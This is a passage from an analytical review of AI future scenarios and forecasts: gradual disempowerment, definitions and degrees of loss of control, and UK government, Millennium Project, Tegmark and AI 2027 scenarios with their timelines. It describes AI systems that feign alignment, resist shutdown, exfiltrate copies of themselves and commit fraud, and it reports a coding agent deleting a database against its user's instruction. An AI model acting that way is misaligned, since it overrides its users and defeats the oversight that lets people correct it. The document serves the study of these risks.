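A more serious difficulty is that the theory is hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues say that people have never seen a society that could do without them. This explains why the danger is easy to miss, but it also means there is no direct evidence of how such a society would behave. Relative disempowerment could look like success for a long time, with fast growth, less crime and better public services. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as labour's share of income and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. A fall in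 the human share of income or decisions would show that people were doing less, but not that institutions had stopped serving them.

The argument therefore identifies pressures that could make people politically irrelevant, but it doesn't show how strong they are. This is enough to justify a scenario, but not to claim that disempowerment would be permanent.

### Two stories of replacement

Theodore Gordon's "The Rise and Fall of the Robot Empire" is one of the six stories that the Millennium Project based on its panel's answers, and it covers the next thousand years. Robots begin with dull and dangerous jobs, such as cleaning sewers and clearing mines. By 2200, there are about 100 million of them, and they can repair and copy themselves. In 2235, their owners link most of them into one network as a cheap way to make each one smarter, and the linked robots then share everything they learn.

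The robots go on to become teachers, artists and politicians. People ask what is left for them, and the answer is leisure, learning and the joy of life, although the robots seem to be better at these too. Humans become a lower caste, "tolerated and somewhat pitied" by the machines. As resources run short, most go to the robots, which use them more efficiently. Gordon's scenario is close to what Kulveit and colleagues named absolute disempowerment about 25 years later.

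Around 2500, people begin to rebel. Commandos led by hereditary "general-priests" study the robots' weaknesses and, over three generations, take away the robots' ability to reproduce. Humans regain control, but by 3000 few are still wholly biological. Gordon describes unaltered twentieth-century humans as "essentially obsolete".

The weakest part of the story is the recovery, because the robots outthink people in every way and share all their knowledge, yet fail to notice a plot that lasts for generations. Gordon attributes the victory to human ingenuity, secrecy and randomness, and admits only that the next stage was "tricky". He also skips the middle of the argument, with robots becoming politicians in the story without anyone losing a wage or a vote.

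"Transformation Economy", one of the UK Government Office for Science's five scenarios for 2030, covers the steps that Gordon leaves out. From 2029, AI can do most tasks that a person could do remotely, at a much lower cost than hiring someone. Office work is therefore automated first, whereas Gordon's robots started with manual labour. Only half of the people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones, often with lower pay. Junior recruitment collapses in many sectors, but experts remain in demand, and jobs that require physical presence are fairly stable.

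Economic growth is also far below Korinek and Suh's 18 per cent a year. Unemployed people spend less, and most of the profits go to American companies, so the United Kingdom gains almost nothing from its higher productivity. This problem doesn't arise in Korinek and Suh's model because a single household owns the machines and spends or invests all the income from them. A collapse in wages could thus accompany either a boom or stagnation, depending partly on who receives the profits.

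By 2030, people in "Transformation Economy" have lost much of their bargaining power but kept their political influence. There are large protests, and AI is the decisive issue in politics. Managers still approve the most important decisions, though they overrule AI less and less often. Looking ahead to 2040, the Office expects that physical work will probably be widely automated and that people will keep losing influence as they delegate more decisions. The scenario assumes that the UK government does not intervene, because the Office wants officials to test their own policies against it. It therefore includes no new support for the unemployed, but the Office is not predicting that a government would offer none.

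Whether a scenario makes people unnecessary also depends on assumptions other than how capable the machines are. In the same set, "Augmented Growth" has the same score for AI capability as "Transformation Economy", 3 out of 5, but scores 2 for job losses instead of 4. Laws, customs and a shortage of computing keep people involved in most tasks, though the Office warns that these barriers may not last. Many firms also use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff. Unemployment stays level and wages rise.

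### Replacement without loss of control

Amadori and colleagues sort experts' views about advanced AI into three doctrines:

- Dominance: the first country or company to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over all the others.
- Extinction: humanity loses control of AI that is far more capable than people, and either dies out or permanently loses its power.
- Replacement: AI takes over much or nearly all of the work that people do, but states and economies continue in a recognizable form.

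In the most extreme version of the replacement doctrine, nobody needs to work, but people still own the machines and buy what they make. Amadori and colleagues place essays by Amodei and by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in this group. Both men expect demand for human labour to disappear eventually, and they propose measures such as taxes on capital and a universal basic income in response. People could therefore become unnecessary as workers and still remain in control, as long as ownership and law are still respected once labour is worth almost nothing.

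In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people without jobs would keep their property and political rights. Amadori and colleagues cite the paper under the extinction doctrine, which includes the possibility that people gradually hand over control as machines replace them. Someone who accepts this version of the extinction doctrine could agree with someone who accepts the replacement doctrine about every job that AI will take, but they would disagree about whether people without jobs can keep their property and rights.

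Gordon's story doesn't fit any of the three. People lose control of the machines in the story but later regain it, and supporters of the extinction doctrine generally consider regaining control impossible.

Most people could also lose their political influence while humans remain in control. Amadori and colleagues describe the "intelligence curse", an idea of Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, which compares AI to oil much as Kulveit and colleagues do. Rulers who can get their wealth from AI have less reason to educate their citizens or respect their freedoms. The dominance doctrine leads to a similar result on a larger scale, since whoever controls the most advanced AI could dictate terms to the rest of the world. A citizen with no job and no effective vote may see little difference between rule by a machine and rule by a person, but people can still persuade or overthrow a human ruler, at least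 until machines provide all of the ruler's security.

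## How scenario sets treat loss of human control

Loss of human control means, roughly, that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Scenario builders have to treat it separately from machines replacing human workers, because either can happen without the other. They have represented loss of control as a score, an ending, a past disaster and a permanent way of life. These treatments are hard to compare because people disagree about what the term covers, especially about whether it includes cases in which people regain control.

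### What counts as losing control

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists four kinds of control that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished in 2020. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it waits for a safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a service station. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger wherever it calculates would be best, without waiting for an order. With each kind, the passenger has less say over what the car does but may be happier with the results.

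Someone who delegates a decision still has control as long as they can take the decision back. The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes two ways of losing that ability. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI because of competition or because they trust its judgement. Gradual disempowerment would be an example. In active loss of control, AI systems get round human oversight or work against it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* concentrates on systems that seek power, because it would be much harder to recover from a system that resists correction than from one that is only unpredictable.

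Definitions of loss of control differ mainly on whether it includes cases where humans could regain control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compare two definitions that many experts helped to write. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could be temporary. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires AI systems to be outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

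In 2025, an AI coding system deleted a company's live database after its user told it to change nothing. Read literally, the Code's definition covers this case because the user could not reliably direct the system, but the Report's definition does not, because people easily regained control. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such small incidents, since the Code classes loss of control as a risk to the whole European market. They also looked at other industries and found that definitions there vary just as much. In road safety, for instance, loss of control can mean a skid from which a driver may recover in a second.

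*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) sorts cases by whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". Emergency planners can prepare a response to the first kind, which may be accidents or the work of a hostile AI system. They can do nothing about the second kind once it has happened, but preparing beforehand can turn a case of the second kind into one of the first. If a country makes its power grid, hospitals and army resilient enough, an AI system that could have taken control permanently might instead cause an emergency in which people can regain control, though with great difficulty.

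*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that people can recover only if they have systems at every level that can absorb a failure, reset and rebuild. Whether people can regain control therefore depends on the systems and skills they have kept as well as on what the machines can do. A scenario in which hospital staff can still work from paper records might end quite differently from one in which nobody remembers how, even if the AI is identical.

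*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines humanity as permanently disempowered only when it has no realistic means of regaining its influence, though people may be alive and even prosperous. Delegating to machines is not enough, because people may still be able to overrule or replace them.

### Three degrees

Stix and colleagues respond to the disagreement by distinguishing three degrees:

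- Deviation: an AI system causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control: the damage is great, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible.
- Strict loss of control: the harm is as severe as it could be and permanent, as in human extinction.

The degrees are based on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, as distinct from repairing the damage. The researchers compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall without standing the fallen ones up again.

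"CyberChain Reaction", a 2025 scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, describes a bounded loss of control. An AI system shuts human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People have no clear path to regaining control, so the scenario fits the International AI Safety Report's definition of the term. But they eventually take the affected systems offline and begin a slow recovery.

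To see where published scenarios fall, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were detailed enough for an estimate of their economic cost, which the researchers used to measure both severity and persistence. The costs ranged from about $30 billion to $550 trillion, so they converted them to a logarithmic scale:

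score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. Deviation ends and bounded loss of control begins at $1.4 billion, which scores 62. The researchers took this threshold from a 2011 US government assessment of which disasters count as national events, and adjusted it for inflation. The least costly of the 12 scenarios scores 71, so none is a deviation. Eight are bounded: two about infrastructure failures, two about engineered pandemics, and one each about war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. The other four are strict, and all end in human extinction.

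The chart's two axes show the same information, because each scenario has the same cost estimate on both and all 12 therefore lie on a diagonal line. Stix and colleagues consider severity and persistence roughly equivalent for these scenarios, but the two could easily differ in others. For example, a war that AI started by mistake could kill millions in a day and then stop. Machines that ruled kindly forever would be impossible to remove but might have no economic cost. The middle degree is also very broad, with costs at its upper end nearly 400,000 times those at its lower end.

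The researchers exclude gradual disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature", along with any loss of control that turns out well. They also note that extinction is unusually easy to quantify, which may have inflated its share of the 12. The exclusions are reasonable for a study of emergencies, but many long-range scenarios describe slow or comfortable transfers of power, which don't clearly fit any of the three degrees.

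### Control as a score

The Government Office for Science includes human control of AI in a factor called Security, which it scores from 1 to 5 in each of its scenarios for 2030. At a score of 1, AI systems often act in unintended ways and evade human control, nobody can fully explain their reasoning, and malfunctions and misuse are severe and widespread. At 5, the systems act as intended and people can understand their reasoning, though some misuse continues.

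A score can show partial control, unlike a yes-or-no answer. But the Security score combines two problems, AI that its operators cannot control and AI that criminals or hostile states misuse. "Open Frontier" scores 2 because it has both. Attackers use freely available AI to break into computer systems faster than defenders can protect them, and operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, some of which cause service outages. A planner who saw only the score could not tell whether to fund policing or safety research.

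The score also misses passive loss of control. "Transformation Economy" scores 4 because its AI systems generally do what their operators want, even though people steadily lose influence by delegating decisions to them.

### Control lost at the end of the story

The Office's "Take-Off" combines active and passive loss. Training has accidentally given the leading AI system goals that include resisting human control, and its developers do not know. Officials and executives dismiss warnings because they are in an arms race with China, and they let the system run critical infrastructure. People still sign off on major decisions, but they struggle to understand the system's recommendations and almost always approve them. The story stops in 2030, before anyone finds out what the system will do. In its outlook to 2040, the Office mentions attempts by the system to gain more power and, in the most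 extreme case, a threat to humanity's existence.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios in full. One of them, "Take-off", begins with companies using AI to speed up AI research and neglecting safety. A few employees suspect that the systems only appear to share the company's aims, but executives ignore their concerns. The scenario has two endings. In "Loss of Control", the systems have only pretended to serve humanity and are quietly reshaping the world for purposes their developers never intended. In "The Cognitive Revolution", self-improving AI brings abundance.

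However, "The Cognitive Revolution" also includes government led by machines. People may therefore give up control deliberately in one ending and unknowingly in the other. The title "Loss of Control" fits only active loss of control.

In another of the five scenarios, people regain control within weeks. Copies of an AI agent called Nova get out of their developer's control in late 2027 and make about $140,000 from online fraud. The developer, the US military's cyber command and the main cloud companies then shut them down. That sum is a ten-thousandth of the $1.4 billion threshold, so the incident would count as a deviation even if the clean-up cost a thousand times as much. Yet the incident affects later events more than its cost would suggest. Governments that had ignored researchers' warnings hold a summit and pay for safety research, and the United States and China later agree not to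 release more capable models to the public.

In the Millennium Project's "End of Humanity and the Rise of Phoenix", civilization collapses before machines take over. Small nuclear wars, engineered poisons, climate change and mass migration ruin most of the world in the twenty-first century. In the twenty-second century, groups in safer areas create artificial life forms to manage their energy, food, water and communications. The life forms restore order in several regions, but by then many people have given up and escaped into drugs and virtual pleasures. Humans die out by the twenty-fourth century. In the year 3000, the artificial life forms, now a system of robots, computers and networks, are preparing to leave the solar system.

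Jerome Glenn, the story's main author, leaves the cause of extinction uncertain. New diseases keep appearing, but Glenn also suggests that the machines may have seen people as a danger and killed the survivors. That would be strict loss of control, whereas if disease killed everyone, the machines may have been doing their jobs until the end. Preventing such a future would require knowing the cause, because better medicine would help against disease and better safeguards against the machines. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that every step from an initial failure to extinction needs its own explanation, including why survivors could not adapt or recover. Glenn explains the collapse in some detail but barely explains the extinction.

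### Past disasters and lasting coexistence

In "Ouroboros", one of the thousand-year scenarios by Haqq-Misra and colleagues, an AI catastrophe has already happened. Humans are in control again, but most of them have no share in that control. The oligarchs who rose to power after the catastrophe have private bunkers underground and on the Moon, while everyone else hopes that technology will keep society stable. Specialized tools keep improving, but people understand less and less about how whole systems work. This makes another recovery less likely, since people would have to rebuild systems that nobody fully understands.

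In other scenarios, humans live indefinitely alongside machines they don't control. In the Millennium Project's "The Great Divides", people who reject advanced technology and people who have merged with it live in uneasy separation for several hundred years. The merged group then creates artificial life forms. One of the first finds and destroys weapons that terrorists left behind, and its success leads to many more. By 3000, the artificial life forms are independent, and no human in either group can comprehend their full variety. People believe these life forms help keep the peace.

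Some of them have also secretly attached themselves to people who reject technology. They occasionally make objects seem alive, which strengthens their hosts' belief that nature is full of spirits. Nobody in the story suffers from this, but the hosts have lost some control over their own beliefs and could not object.

"Deus Ex Machina", by Haqq-Misra and colleagues, describes an even more comfortable future. Sentient AI has left Earth and is building enormous structures across the solar system. It left behind a few technological "gifts" that provide everyone on Earth with plenty. No one controls the AI and there is no clear way to regain control, so the scenario fits the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control. It has no place on the chart by Stix and colleagues because they count only harmful outcomes.

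In the grid behind the thousand-year set, "Deus Ex Machina" counts as rule by all, the most democratic value available. That value describes politics among humans, but AI occupies far more of the solar system than they do. The grid has a factor for whether technology can act without humans, but none for whether people could intervene if they wanted to. Scenario builders who care about human control would need to add that factor.

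### Ruling it out at the start

Scenario builders can also exclude some kinds of loss of control before they write any scenarios. Haqq-Misra and colleagues assumed that humans have not gone extinct, which rules out every future that Stix and colleagues classed as strict loss of control. Haqq-Misra's group also excluded societies on the verge of a major turning point, so a scenario can include a transfer of power to machines in its history, as "Ouroboros" does, but cannot show it happening.

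The assumptions are better suited to studying how people and their technology develop together than to guiding astronomers' searches. The researchers acknowledge that relics of extinct civilizations could be the most prominent signs of technology in the galaxy, but leave these for later work. The machines in "End of Humanity and the Rise of Phoenix" are the kind of thing a telescope might detect, because they have outlived their makers and are about to travel to other stars, but the thousand-year set contains nothing like them.

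All ten scenarios assume that humans survive, but not that they have any power. "Deus Ex Machina" arguably includes a permanent loss of human control, though a reader could easily conclude from the survival assumption that the set leaves out such cases.

### Tegmark's twelve outcomes

In *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book for general readers, the physicist Max Tegmark described twelve outcomes for the next 10,000 years. He answered the same questions about each, including whether superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) exists, whether humans exist, and whether they are in control, safe and happy. Because control and safety are separate questions, he could describe people under a "benevolent dictator" AI, for example, as safe but not in control.

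Tegmark says humans are in control in the outcomes he calls "enslaved god", "1984" and "reversion", and tentatively says the same of "egalitarian utopia". He says they are partially in control in "gatekeeper" and "protector god", and not in control in "libertarian utopia", "benevolent dictator" and "zookeeper". The question does not arise in "conquerors", "descendants" and "self-destruction", because no humans are left.

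A scenario can count as human control even if most people in it have no control. In Tegmark's "1984", a human surveillance state bans research that could lead to superintelligence. Tegmark counts humans as being in control because the rulers are human, though an ordinary citizen may have no more influence than a person kept alive by the AI in "zookeeper".

Tegmark's set also omits an important outcome, in which people gradually hand power to many ordinary AI systems, none of them far more capable than a person. In all of his scenarios where humans are alive but have lost control, superintelligence exists.

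### Who holds control in each scenario

The table compares all these scenarios. Few of the writers say whether people could regain control, so many entries in the last column are inferences from the plots. The last twelve rows are Tegmark's outcomes, and the brackets show his answer on whether humans are in control.

| Scenario | Who holds control | How control passed | Can people regain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
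| Open Frontier (UK) | Mostly people | Operators lost some systems through accidents, sabotage or flawed goals | Not always, as some systems avoid shutdown |
| Take-Off (UK) | Increasingly, one AI system | Flawed training, then hasty adoption in an arms race | Undecided in 2030 |
| The Nova incident | People, after a brief lapse | An AI agent escaped its developer's control | Yes, within weeks |
| Take-off: Loss of Control | AI systems with unintended goals | People trusted systems that only appeared to serve them | Doubtful |
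| Take-off: The Cognitive Revolution | Machines lead the government | People benefited from self-improving AI and let it govern | Only if they can still replace it |
| End of Humanity and the Rise of Phoenix | Machines | Failing societies relied on them, then humans died out | No |
| The Rise and Fall of the Robot Empire | Robots, then people again | Robots outperformed people at everything | Yes, after three generations of planning |
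| Ouroboros | Human oligarchs | They rose to power after an AI catastrophe | A few people already have |
| The Great Divides | People run their own communities, and nobody controls the artificial life forms | People who had merged with technology created them | Unlikely |
| Deus Ex Machina | People on Earth, AI everywhere else | Sentient AI left Earth | Unlikely |
| Libertarian utopia | Property owners, the richest of them machines (no) | Machines out-earned people | Unlikely |
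| Benevolent dictator | An AI ruler (no) | Most people accept its strict rules | Only if the AI allows it |
| Egalitarian utopia | People (yes, tentatively) | It did not pass | They never lost it |
| Gatekeeper | People, within one limit (partially) | They built an AI to prevent any other superintelligence | Not over that limit |
| Protector god | A hidden AI, though people feel in charge (partially) | The AI intervenes without their noticing | Only if the AI allows it |
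| Enslaved god | People who confine a superintelligence (yes) | It has not passed | They still have it, but could lose it |
| Conquerors | AI (no humans left) | AI got rid of everyone | No |
| Descendants | AI (no humans left) | People accepted machines as their heirs and died out | No |
| Zookeeper | AI (no) | AI took over and kept some people alive | No |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state (yes) | It did not pass to machines | Humans never lost it, though most citizens did |
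| Reversion | People with simple technology (yes) | They gave up advanced technology | They never lost it |
| Self-destruction | Nobody (no humans left) | People destroyed themselves before building superintelligence | No |

People regain control from machines only in the Nova incident, the Robot Empire and "Ouroboros". The Nova incident has the most convincing recovery, because people still run the computers that the copies need and can switch those computers off. The rebels in the Robot Empire don't have this advantage. Writers who want a believable recovery have to decide early in the story what people will still control.

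### Separating capability from control

The choice of scenarios can make it impossible to tell what causes a loss of control. In the Government Office for Science's 2026 set, only one scenario has the highest score for AI capability, and it also has the lowest score for Security.

| Scenario | Capability | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 |
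| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 |

The contrast between "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" shows that less capable AI is not automatically safe, but the set has no such comparison for the most capable AI. Suppose officials test a plan to let AI run part of the electricity grid and find that it works in "Augmented Growth" but fails in "Take-Off". They could not tell whether it failed because the AI was so capable or because nobody could control it. They should keep the most advanced systems away from the grid permanently if capability is the problem, but could use them once researchers had made them reliable if the problem is control.

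The average Security score rises from 3 at capability 1 to 4.5 at capability 3, then drops to 1 at capability 5. This pattern comes from the Office's choice of five combinations out of thousands, so it may not be evidence that AI becomes safer as it improves and then suddenly becomes dangerous.

In the Office's defence, high capability and poor control may well go together. In "Take-Off", AI speeds up its own development, which leaves people less time to check each new system, and governments take risks because even a small lead could be decisive. Stix and colleagues also point out that some writers discuss loss of control only in connection with superintelligence. For those writers, high capability is part of the definition.

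AI that speeds up other research can also speed up safety research. In "Licensed Utopia", one of the endings by Özcan and colleagues, millions of automated researchers help people find a method for keeping superhuman AI under control. Governments then agree on a licensing system to enforce its use.

Sienicki and Sienicki express the relationship as a gap:

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

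Here *C*<sub>AI</sub> is what AI systems can do at time *t*, and *C*<sub>control</sub> is the ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is only shorthand. It does show that progress in AI widens the gap only if people's ability to control it grows more slowly. The UK's Security score is closer to a measure of the gap, so a fall in the score could mean either that AI has become more capable or that safeguards have become weaker.

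The Office could fix this by scoring safeguards separately and adding a scenario with capability 5 and good control. It could also give "Take-Off" two endings, as the Centre for Future Generations did with its own version. "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, also has two endings, one in which people keep control and one in which they lose it.

The Centre's set has the opposite gap. It is of little use to anyone worried about losing control of less capable systems, because its builders deleted the slow-progress worlds in which this safety problem remains unsolved. A planner could fill both gaps by using the two sets together. For less capable AI, "Slow Burn" shows good control and "Open Frontier" shows poor control. For the most capable AI, "Licensed Utopia" shows good control and either version of "Take-Off" shows poor control.

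## Putting probabilities and dates on scenarios

Most scenarios in which people lose control of AI come without probabilities. Some writers add probabilities or dates, which puts their work between a scenario and a forecast. They might write one dated story as their best guess, estimate the chance of each broad class of futures, or pick events from a story and ask forecasters how likely each is.

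### A story written as a best guess

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario with specific dates. In it, AI surpasses people at every task by the end of 2027. Unlike most scenario builders, Kokotajlo and his colleagues call their scenario a best guess and say they aim for predictive accuracy. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025.

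In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each of its AI systems to speed up research on the next. China steals one of them in February 2027. By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and secretly pursues its own goals. Evidence of this leaks in October, and the story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 because it fears falling behind China, and humanity loses control. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down.

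The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. This process led them to the race ending, though they had not been aiming for a particular one. They added the slowdown because they wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The race ending is therefore closer to a forecast, and the slowdown is closer to an exploratory scenario. The story gives no probability for either ending.

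The forecast is also firmer for 2025 and 2026 than for later years. For those two years, Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly extended existing trends in computing, algorithms and test scores. In 2027, AI starts to speed up AI research substantially, so small errors in the forecast compound. In the story, AI takes about a year to go from doing most of an OpenBrain engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything. That was roughly the team's median guess, but they thought it could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

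Extra detail makes any story less likely, and AI 2027 has a lot of it. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, agrees that many of the concrete details are unlikely and says the team tried to get the most important points right. That is a reasonable aim, but someone who reads only the story can't easily tell which points those are.

### Why the most likely year is not the median

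When "AI 2027" came out, its writers thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to reach this level, but they also thought it would probably take longer. The most likely year is called the mode. The median is the date by which there is a 50 per cent chance that the event has happened. An invented forecast shows how far apart the two can be:

| Year | Chance that it happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
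|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| Later or never | 40% | |

The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is a 75 per cent chance that the event does not happen by the end of 2027.

Forecasts of when a new technology will arrive often have a long tail of late dates, because an invention can't arrive before today but could take many decades. For example, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Lifland put a 10 per cent chance on full automation of coding by June 2027, 50 per cent by January 2030 and 90 per cent by October 2070.

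Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing in January 2024 and had moved to 2028 by publication. Lifland's was 2031. The team kept the original date because 2027 still seemed plausible and rewriting a nearly finished draft would have taken a long time. The choice is defensible, since a story has to happen in some year, but putting the year in the title made the scenario easy to mistake for a confident prediction.

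In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers did just that, or compared the old mode with a newer median. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was December 2030. Comparing this with 2027 would suggest that the forecast had slipped by more than three years, although the median had moved by about two and a half. The project accepts part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

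### How the dates have moved

The two forecasters' median dates for artificial general intelligence have moved both earlier and later. They use the term to mean AI that can match or beat the best human specialists at almost any mental task.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
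| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier |

The later dates in 2025 came partly from a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind "AI 2027" had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Events in 2025 also moved at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to about 75 per cent in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Coding systems then improved faster than the team had expected, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier.

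The biggest recent change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

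Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, a level reached five months later in the "AI 2027" scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent.

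Lifland and colleagues updated the model by keeping only the simulated runs in which AI had multiplied the pace by 1.7 in November 2026. In the median run, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2027. They got a later date when they also required the runs to match the slower pace of May 2026, and simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Discarding runs that don't fit the evidence is a sound way to update a forecast if the model is right, but so few runs fit that the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

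Other forecasters are less convinced. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's estimate concerns only the automation of AI research. AI that excels at research might still lack the data it needs to master other fields. Anyone who already expected this bottleneck has no reason to change their mind because of METR's findings.

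The November forecasts are also conditional, because they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Suppose the chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028 is 50 per cent without a slowdown, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 50 = 40 per cent. Lifland and colleagues are calling for a slowdown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the most advanced work. If the forecast helped to persuade governments to slow development, its assumption would no longer hold.

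### A sequel with two assumptions changed

A best-guess story is also useful as a baseline for other scenarios. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two assumptions of "AI 2027". OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind it, and its AI, Agent-4, does not accept being shut down.

Agent-4 expects its developers to discover its real goals, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy and allies with China's leading AI. American officials have Agent-4 and a competitor's system test each other for hidden goals, then order OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. The Chinese company that holds the stolen copy decides to freeze it too, but the copy secretly sends itself to computers around the world before the shutdown finishes. Agent-4 later publishes itself online and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American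 dominance.

The sequel keeps the date at 2027, although this was nobody's median estimate, because changing too many things at once would make it hard to tell what caused the different outcome. This is a good principle, but the sequel only partly follows it, since it also makes AI slightly easier to align with human goals, the American government more competent, and AI better at persuasion. Even separating the effects of just the two main changes, competitors and resistance from Agent-4, would take four stories, one for each combination.

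The AI Futures Project said that "AI 2027" was not a recommendation. It has also published "AI 2040: Plan A", which it cites when describing the international agreement it would like to see after an industry-wide pause.

### Weighting classes of futures

One story can't give the overall chance that people lose control, because control could be lost in many other ways. Forecasters can instead divide all possible futures into classes. They estimate the probability of each class, then the probability of losing control if that class comes about. Multiplying the two gives each class's share of the risk, and adding up the shares gives the total:

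P(loss) = sum over all classes of P(class) × P(loss if that class holds)

In this example, with invented numbers, the classes differ in how fast AI improves over the next ten years:

| Class | Chance of the class | Chance of losing control in it | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 30% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Steady progress | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Fast progress | 20% | 30% | 6.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 8.8% |

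About two-thirds of the risk comes from fast progress, the least likely class, so researchers would learn most by studying it. Doubling the risk estimate for fast progress from 30 to 60 per cent would raise the total to 14.8 per cent, while doubling the estimate for slow progress from 1 to 2 per cent would raise it only to 9.1 per cent.

The calculation works only if every future belongs to exactly one class. Suppose someone adds a fourth class, an arms race between the United States and China, with a 25 per cent chance and a 20 per cent risk of losing control. This adds 5 points and brings the total to 13.8 per cent. But every arms race also happens in a world of slow, steady or fast progress, so the calculation counts those futures twice, and the four chances add up to 125 per cent. Dividing everything by 1.25 brings the chances back to 100 per cent and the total to 11 per cent. The correct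 total is still 8.8 per cent, because adding a class doesn't change the risk.

Forecasters who think an arms race matters should split the existing classes. For example, they could split fast progress into one class with an arms race (10 per cent likely, with a 40 per cent risk) and one without (10 per cent likely, with a 20 per cent risk). Together these contribute 4 + 2 = 6 percentage points to the total risk, the same as before the split.

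Gaps also make the total uncertain. If the three original classes covered only 90 per cent of possible futures, in the same proportions, they would contribute 7.9 per cent. The true total could be from 7.9 to 17.9 per cent, depending on what happens in the remaining 10 per cent of futures.

Few published sets could be used in this calculation as they are, because their scenarios can overlap, as the UK government's five do. Forecasters would first have to redefine them as classes that don't overlap, using something measurable on a fixed date. Experts may also disagree about the inputs. If they put the chance of fast progress between 10 and 40 per cent, and the risk under fast progress between 10 and 50 per cent, that class alone contributes between 1 and 20 points. Publishing only the 8.8 would hide this disagreement.

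### Forecasting the events in a scenario

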